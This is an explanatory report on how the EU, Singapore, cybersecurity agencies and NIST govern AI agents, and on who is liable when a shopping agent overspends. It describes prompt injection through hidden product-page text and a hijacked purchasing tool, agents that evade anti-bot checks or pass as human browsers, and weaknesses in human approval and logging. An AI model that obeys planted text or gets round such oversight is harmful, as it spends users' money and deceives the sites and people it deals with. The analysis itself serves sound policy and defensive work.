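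The easy response for a provider is to exclude recruitment in the agent's terms of use. If an employer uses the agent to rank applicants anyway, Article 25 of the EU AI Act can transfer the provider's duties to the employer. A company with ten staff could become responsible for the technical documentation of an agent that it can't inspect. This is fair to the provider, who warned against that use, but the company probably couldn't meet those duties.

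Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 12 will require automatic logs. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to override or stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months and to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a study of how these rules fit agents, concludes that high-risk agents can't currently comply if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. A provider can make drift easier to trace, though, by fixing the model version and recording every change to the tools. The study also advises providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. But nobody can write a complete inventory for an agent that can find new tools as it runs. The Act may therefore push providers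 towards a short list of permitted tools, even though it has no explicit rule of least privilege.

EU data protection law already applies to organisations that use agents. The newsletter writer adamleonsmith, in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, reports that Spain's data protection authority published 71 pages of guidance on agents in February 2026 and adopted a "rule of 2". In the version Meta published in 2025, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these three abilities:

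- reading untrusted material
- reaching sensitive data or systems
- changing things or communicating with the outside world

A printer agent that reads product pages, has access to the user's mailbox and can send email has all three. Removing its access to the mailbox would bring it within the rule, as long as it can't reach other sensitive data.

### Singapore divides the work inside a company

Singapore's government launched its framework for agentic AI in January 2026, as MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

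The current text is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which the country's media and technology regulator revised in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It suggests how to divide responsibility within a company:

- Leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may reach.
- Product teams build, test and monitor the agents, and teach people to use them.
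- Security teams set minimum protections and regularly try to break them.
- Users follow the policies, attend training and report problems.

IMDA also recommends giving each agent a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically. An agent should never have more authority than the person who authorised it. Companies should prefer hard limits to instructions, for example by blocking a tool instead of telling the agent not to use it.

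The regulator wants people to approve or reject actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an action and how quickly they respond, since few rejections and fast answers may mean that reviewers aren't reading the requests. This is a sensible response to the approval fatigue seen in Claude Code, but a careful reviewer will also reject very little if the agent rarely makes mistakes. Planting test requests that should be rejected would show whether reviewers are paying attention.

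One of the framework's case studies shows what tiered permissions look like in practice. A company called Dayos sorts support tickets by how much damage a mistake could do:

| Share of tickets | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer, subject to biweekly audits |
| 30% | Corrections to data mappings, failed connections | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
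| 10% | Security changes, new software releases | Nothing |

Password resets are a surprising choice for the lowest tier, because attackers often try to get into accounts by asking a help desk for a reset. Dayos treats them as fully reversible, but restoring the password after an audit days later doesn't retrieve whatever an attacker has already copied.

Many companies will buy their agents from someone else. IMDA advises them to set out each side's duties in the contract and to ask the vendor for access keys with narrow permissions and logs of what the agent does. If the vendor can't provide these, the company should choose another vendor or keep the agent away from sensitive data. A bank can negotiate these terms, but a small shop usually has to accept the vendor's standard ones, so limiting the agent's access is the only part of this advice it can rely on.

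### The cybersecurity agencies advise low-risk tasks only

The strictest advice comes from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), published on 1 May by agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access.

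In their example of what can go wrong, a company gives the agent that handles its purchasing wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only once, at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments through it. The logs look normal because every action appears under the trusted agent's name.

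The agencies' recommendations would block this attack at several points. Each agent would have its own cryptographic identity, and the company would keep a register of agents and refuse any that weren't on it. The company's systems would recheck permissions at each action, people would approve high-stakes actions, and agents would be unable to alter the logs.

The guidance is less clear about who should do all this. It has separate sections for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, and labels each with its main audience. The deployment and operation sections are both addressed to vendors and operators, so a vendor and its customer could each assume that the other was monitoring the agent, unless their contract assigns that job.

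### NIST is still asking questions

In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out NIST's idea for a project on agents and invited comments. Among other things, they asked:

- How can an organisation apply least privilege when it can't fully predict what an agent will need to do?
- How can it link an agent's identity to the person who approves the agent's actions?
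- How can it make sure that agents' logs are tamper-proof and verifiable?

The project would build working examples from commercial products and existing standards such as OAuth, then publish a guide for other organisations. NIST received more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a talk on 10 November, still described the work as a planned project.

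The first phase will cover only agents inside an organisation, where it is easier to control both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work. Starting with internal agents is reasonable, but the first phase won't help a shop decide whether to trust a stranger's agent.

The paper complements NIST's broader *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which supports industry standards, open protocols and research into agent identity and security. The initiative's guidelines will be voluntary. It also has a commercial and political purpose, since its stated aims include wide adoption of agents and "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

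In August 2025, NIST also proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, with one version for single agents and another for groups of agents. US federal agencies must already use that catalogue, so these controls could have more practical effect than NIST's other work on agents.

### Four points of comparison

The instruments have similar aims, but they differ in how precise they are:

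| | EU AI Act (high-risk uses) | Singapore's framework | Cybersecurity agencies | NIST's paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named responsible person | The deployer assigns trained people to oversee the system | Each agent answers to a person, a department or a supervising agent | Company policy defines legal accountability and who owns the risk | Asks how to link agents to people |
| Least privilege | No explicit rule, but security must suit the risk | Only the tools and data the task needs | Only the permissions the task needs, checked at each action | Asks how to apply it to unpredictable agents |
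| Human oversight | People can override or stop the system | People approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | People approve high-stakes actions, and agents stop when uncertain | Asks how to tie approvals to a person |
| Record-keeping | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Logs of actions, decisions and interactions | Logs that agents can't alter | Asks how to make logs tamper-proof |

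Singapore's rule on responsibility is too loose. If an agent answers to a supervising agent, or to a department where no one has been made responsible for it, an investigator may find no one who knew what the agent was doing. Naming one responsible person would probably help, as naming a safety lead did on some tasks in Srinivasan and colleagues' study.

The instruments also conflict in at least three places. One is whether agents should do sensitive tasks at all. The cybersecurity agencies would keep agents away from them, but Singapore's framework includes a case study of Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose agent runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a credential that lists the records the agent may use and caps the total payment. Salaries and bank details stay inside secure hardware, and the agent works with reference numbers. Terminal 3 sells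 privacy technology, so its account isn't neutral, but the design shows that an agent can do a sensitive task without access to the sensitive data. An organisation that can't build something similar should probably follow the agencies.

A second conflict is over delegation. Under Singapore's framework, an agent generally shouldn't be able to transfer its permissions, so a shopping agent couldn't pass any of its authority to a helper that compares prices. The agencies would allow this if the delegation expired at a set time and the system recorded who had granted what to whom. The agencies' rule seems better because companies already use teams of agents and need a safe way for them to share work.

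Naming the principal may also conflict with privacy. Under the EU's guidelines, an agent should tell people whom it acts for, while the registry proposed at Hadfield's workshop would hide the principal's name from counterparties unless something went wrong. An agent could satisfy both by naming its principal to the people it writes to and showing websites only a pseudonym. However, a shop with human staff on its support chat would then learn the name.

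Some duties are still unassigned. A register of approved agents works inside a company, but no official body has explained how a public website should check its visitors' agents. One company may supply the model, another build the agent and a third connect it to its own data. Before the EU's high-risk rules begin, none of these instruments clearly makes any of the three companies responsible for testing the combined system.

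### What agent providers actually disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on practice. It covers 30 agents, selected from 95 candidates, that were widely used or commercially important and could handle general tasks with little supervision. Twelve were chat products, five worked mainly through a browser or a device's screen, and 13 were business platforms.

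For each agent, the researchers looked for 45 pieces of information in public documents, websites and demonstrations. A second person reviewed every entry. The companies then had four weeks to correct mistakes. Only 23% replied, and four gave substantive comments.

| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about outside testing | 23 |
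| No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI | 21 |
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| No clear statement on site rules, CAPTCHAs or methods of web access | 16 |
| Detailed records of the agent's actions, with its reasoning visible | 10 |
| A stable name and internet addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Cryptographically signed requests | 1 |

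Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, and the researchers found nothing for 135 of the 240 resulting entries. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent had information on just one. Only four agents had a safety report covering the agent itself, not just the underlying model. This matters because an agent's tools and permissions can make a well-tested model dangerous.

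The gap is hard to close with HubSpot's Breeze, which lets companies build their own agents, because HubSpot can't anticipate everything its customers will do with an agent and the customers can't inspect the model. HubSpot has had outside security testing, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. Business platforms also usually rely on their customers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI.

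Six providers state that their crawlers obey robots.txt, the file that sets out a site's rules for crawlers. But agents carrying out a task for a user often ignore it. The argument for this is that they are only doing what the user could do. Browser Use, which makes a browser agent, advertises its ability to get past anti-bot systems. Six agents present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser.

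Human oversight also falls short of the official advice. The cybersecurity agencies and Singapore's regulator want people to be able to interrupt an agent or approve its serious actions. Four agents had no documented way to stop them, and users of Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet had no easy way to step in once a task had started.

The Index has two main limitations. A company may run safety tests without publishing them, so a blank entry doesn't prove that it ran none. The researchers also didn't test the agents, so a documented control may not work, as Michael and Roesner later found with one of the Claude chatbot's approval settings.

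The figures are also only current to 31 December 2025. Since then, Google and Meta have begun signing some of their agents' requests, and the EU's disclosure duty has come into force. Any provider that still lets its agent pass for a person in conversation with people in the EU may now be breaking the law. No comparable law covers robots.txt or signed requests. If a new edition of the Index found that disclosure to people had improved much more than behaviour towards websites, that would be good evidence that binding rules work better than advice.

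## Who has to answer when an agent does harm?

Suppose the shopping agent buys a $900 printer despite the user's $300 limit. The agent can't repay the extra $600 because it owns nothing, and nobody can sue it. The loss has to fall on the user, the agent provider, the model developer, the shop or a payment company. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that even the proposed AI AGENT Act doesn't address when an agent can bind its user to a contract. American courts therefore have to rely on older rules about contracts, accidents, defective products and card payments.

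### Has the user bought a $900 printer?

The user of an agent probably has to answer for the harm it does. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It defines an *electronic agent* as a program that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing each step. Such programs can form a binding contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing. The drafters thought of them as tools whose users are responsible for the results, though they acknowledged in the official comments that courts may have to reconsider this view for software that acts autonomously.

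The Act lets an individual cancel a mistake made while dealing with someone else's program, such as typing 10 instead of 1, if the program gave them no chance to correct it. The rule doesn't fit this case well, because the user's own software made the error and most shops show a confirmation page before taking payment.

A human assistant who spent $900 would probably also bind the user. Under the doctrine of *apparent authority*, the user is bound if their own conduct led the shop to reasonably believe that the assistant could make the purchase, even if the user had privately told the assistant not to. But the user could then claim the $600 from the assistant, who broke a duty to follow instructions. An AI agent owes no such duty, because American law generally treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

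The AI AGENT Act would partly fill this gap. Providers would have to follow users' instructions and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, and they couldn't remove these duties through their terms of service. The FTC could seek penalties from providers who breached these duties, but users wouldn't necessarily get a refund.

In the EU, consumers can generally return goods they bought online within 14 days without giving a reason. If an agent buys a printer its user didn't want, this right may help the user more than any rule about agents.

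### Can the user get the payment reversed?

US federal law limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit. The user gave this agent the card and received the printer, so the purchase probably doesn't qualify. The debit card rules give consumers less protection, because they don't cover a consumer who gave someone else the card or login details unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments.

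Both rules refer to a "person" who uses the card. If a court treats the agent as the user's tool, as the Ninth Circuit did under anti-hacking law, then the user made the payment and it wasn't unauthorised. The bank would then have good grounds to refuse a refund, though it might pay anyway to keep the customer. The user has a much stronger case if the printer never arrives or isn't the one the shop described.

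### Four ways to end up with a $900 printer

Whether the user can pass the loss to someone else depends on what went wrong. These are the likely results under American law:

| Cause | Example | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Vague instruction | The user writes "I can pay $300 this month", and the agent agrees to three monthly payments of $300 | The user |
| Model error | The agent loses track of a clear limit during a long task | The user, unless the provider promised to enforce the limit |
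| Planted text | Hidden text on the product page tells agents that the limit is now $1,000 | The seller who planted it, if the user can find them |
| Ignored limit | A payment company receives a signed limit of $300 and approves $900 | The payment company |

The agent's reading of the vague instruction was reasonable. Davis Wright Tremaine gives a similar example, in which a user asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive one than expected. The user could reply that a well-designed agent would have asked before committing them to $900. That argument is stronger for large sums than for small ones, because asking takes the same effort either way.

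After a model error, the user's complaint is against the provider, whose terms usually limit what it has to pay. The *economic loss rule* is an obstacle to a negligence claim, because under it American courts generally refuse compensation for purely financial losses between parties to a contract. The user's best argument may be that the provider's advertising falsely promised an agent that keeps to budgets.

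A seller who plants text to deceive the agent is deceiving the user, so the user can usually cancel the sale. If a stranger planted the text in a customer review, an honest shop that has already sent the printer can usually keep the sale, and the user has to pursue the stranger or the provider. Prompt injection is so well known that blaming the attacker is a poor excuse for a provider that left out a payment cap.

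If the shop saw the $300 limit, it can't claim it reasonably believed the agent was allowed to spend $900. Under the payment protocol AP2, though, the shop may never see the limit, so it could truthfully say it didn't know.

The user may not be able to tell which of the four happened, because the provider holds most of the logs.

### When the agent belongs to the seller

The best-known ruling on a company's own AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page on the site ruled out claims made after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

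The airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was just part of the website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages for *negligent misrepresentation*, which requires:

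- a duty of care
- an untrue or misleading statement
- carelessness in making it
- reasonable reliance on it
- a resulting loss

This kind of claim matters for agents because it can cover purely financial losses. If a shop's sales agent quotes $300 and the shop then charges $900, the shop would probably have to answer for the quote. But Moffatt read the chatbot's answer himself. If only the user's agent read the quote, a court would have to decide whether the agent's reliance on it counts as the user's.

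*Moffatt* is weak authority. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also relied on contract terms without producing them, so an airline that produced its terms might do better.

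Later American rulings have dealt with companies that supply AI. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal judge in California let a job applicant sue a maker of hiring software, because employers had allegedly delegated part of their decisions to it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's death proceed against a chatbot company. Neither judge decided whether the company was liable.

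### California rules out one excuse

California's general negligence rule makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Since 1 January 2026, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which the bill AB 316 added, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell proposed the bill mainly out of concern about chatbots that had coaxed children into self-harm, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

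The section also covers users. If the agent had damaged the shop's systems and the shop sued, the user couldn't argue in defence that the agent had acted on its own.

But AB 316 doesn't make anyone liable who wasn't liable before. The law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted". The injured person still has to prove their case, and defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. They may also argue that others share the fault, according to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws.

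A provider could therefore argue that nobody could have foreseen this particular error. This comes close to the forbidden defence, because unpredictability is much of what makes an agent autonomous. Courts would be sensible to ask whether the provider could have foreseen the general type of error. A provider can foresee that an agent will sometimes exceed a budget, even if it does not foresee the purchase of the $900 printer.

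### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they weren't negligent, and it explicitly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the old rules. This may cause arguments about which rules apply to agents whose models change every few months.

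The directive doesn't cover the $600, because it applies only to injury, property damage and data loss suffered by a natural person. If the agent also deleted the user's family photos while installing the printer's software, the directive would cover that loss, but it wouldn't cover the loss of business records.

For the photos, the user would have several advantages:

- The provider can't exclude liability in its terms of service.
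- If a defect in the underlying model contributed, the model's developer can be liable too, and the user may claim the full amount from either company.
- If hidden text on a website triggered the deletion, the attacker's part in it doesn't reduce what the provider owes.
- Once the user has shown a plausible case, a court can order the provider to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses.

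The user must still show that the agent was defective, meaning that it didn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect. A provider could argue that nobody is entitled to expect immunity from prompt injection, since no developer can guarantee it. The user's best reply is that people are entitled to expect protection outside the model, such as denying an agent that sets up printers permission to delete photos.

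Manufacturers can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence looks weak for prompt injection, but it could succeed for a new kind of model failure. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so someone who runs a hobbyist's agent may have nobody to claim from.

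### Who should pay?

Under strict liability, the provider would pay whenever its agent exceeded the limit, whether or not the provider had been careless. The best argument for this is that the provider, unlike a single user, can see errors across all its users, correct them, and spread the remaining cost over its prices. The main objection is that providers would also pay for harm caused by vague instructions, so users would have less reason to write clear ones. It would be fairer to apply strict liability only to exact limits that the provider has agreed to enforce, such as "at most $300, including delivery and tax".

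With fault-based liability, the provider pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes express this by comparing the cost of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (p) times its size (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

B < p × L

Suppose one order in 10,000 exceeds its limit by $600, an average loss of 6 cents per order. A payment cap that costs 1 cent per order is worth having, but a human check that costs $2 isn't. This test rewards providers for sensible precautions and doesn't punish them for errors they couldn't reasonably prevent. However, an injured user rarely knows how likely the error was or how much it would have cost to prevent, and an expert who could estimate these would cost far more than a printer. The EU's rules on disclosure and presumptions are meant to deal with a similar problem.

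When an office sends an agent to buy its equipment, there is a good case for making the office answer to outsiders. The office chose the task, set the permissions and benefits from the work, and employers already answer for mistakes their staff make at work. Similarly, the airline in *Moffatt* couldn't blame its chatbot. The objection is that a small business can't inspect the model and usually has to accept the vendor's terms, so it might pay for an error it couldn't prevent and be unable to recover the money from the vendor. The rule would be even harder on ordinary consumers, who would be liable for the agents they deploy.

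Insurance could pay the injured person first and leave the companies to argue about fault later. It could also reward safer designs through lower premiums. But agents' errors may not be independent. If a million users each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $600 in a year, an insurer expects to pay about $60,000. If a faulty update makes all their agents overspend by $600 on the same day, the bill is $600 million. Insurers have reason to worry about this, and in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurance policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance doesn't replace the other rules, because an insurer needs to know whose liability it is covering.

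For small overspends, a refund guarantee from the provider would probably work better than any of these, since few people will go to court over $600.

### Agents and agent-run companies as legal persons

A legal person can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Companies are legal persons, and some politicians want to create companies that AI agents run. Hadfield and colleagues say that personhood could reassure businesses that may be reluctant to deal with an agent they can't sue for breach of contract, and that the law could require an agent-run company to pay taxes and act loyally towards its principals. But they doubt that personhood is necessary, because existing law can hold people and companies responsible. They also warn that owners might use personhood to shift liability onto an agent.

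According to Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026), Argentina's government sent Congress a bill in late May 2026. It would replace the country's 1972 companies law and allow automated companies. Reports disagree about how much human involvement the original text required. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites legal analyses which found that even the most autonomous type of company needed a human representative, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. But iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that the original text didn't require a responsible person.

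On 19 August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the government's senators, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person. She promised "concrete, physical, human" control, but the responsible person could be a human or another company. If that company can have no money, the change would do little more than add a name to the register.

Experts quoted in ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) called the bill a leap into the void. Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind it, sees no reason to think companies run by AI would be less safe, according to Ybarra's *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (2026). The bill had not become law by 2 October, when Abel's *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (2026) attributed it more to a fascination with technology than to any real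 business prospect.

Delaware's proposal is at an earlier stage. A state committee drafted it in June 2026, and the legislature won't consider it until 2027 (Spotlight Delaware, 2026). It matters beyond the state because more than two million companies have their legal home there. Delaware also has a financial interest, since company taxes and fees provide about a third of its revenue. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes another conflict of interest, because the official who would run the scheme promoted it with the founder of a firm that is building for it.

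The draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create an "artificial intelligence company" with one owner and an AI agent as its manager. At first, such companies could operate only in a supervised trial. The trial includes some useful protections:

- The company must tell anyone it deals with who its owner is and that the owner has a liability shield.
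- The agent must keep a signed record of every action.
- The law would presume that the agent intended its actions and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, so nobody has to prove what a program "meant".
- The company may deal only with other organisations, not with individual consumers.

In exchange, the owner would generally not be liable merely because the company was the owner's instrument, provided that it had enough capital when it acted. The reasoning that makes users responsible for their tools would therefore no longer apply. The owner would still be liable for using the company to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, or for letting it do business that the owner knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the draft's main author, compares this protection to that of any limited liability company. Jenkins (2026), a commentator on company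 law, asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of such an entity.

Suppose an artificial intelligence company buys printers for 1,000 small firms, and one error makes it overspend by $600 for each. It owes them $600,000 but has only $100,000. If its liability shield holds, the firms recover about 17 cents of every dollar they lost.

But the draft also requires the owner to keep adding money so that the company stays adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce this duty. Read literally, that duty could make the owner pay the missing $500,000, in which case the shield would protect very little. Jenkins notes that the law professor Ann Lipton also questions whether it would work. Legislators should settle this before they vote, since it decides whether the owner or the customers bear most of the loss.

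They should also consider people who never dealt with the company. The disclosures help a firm decide whether to accept the risk, but they don't protect someone whose home address the agent leaks. The draft lets Delaware's Secretary of State set the minimum capital. The Secretary could base it on the harm an agent might do to outsiders, or require insurance that covers them.
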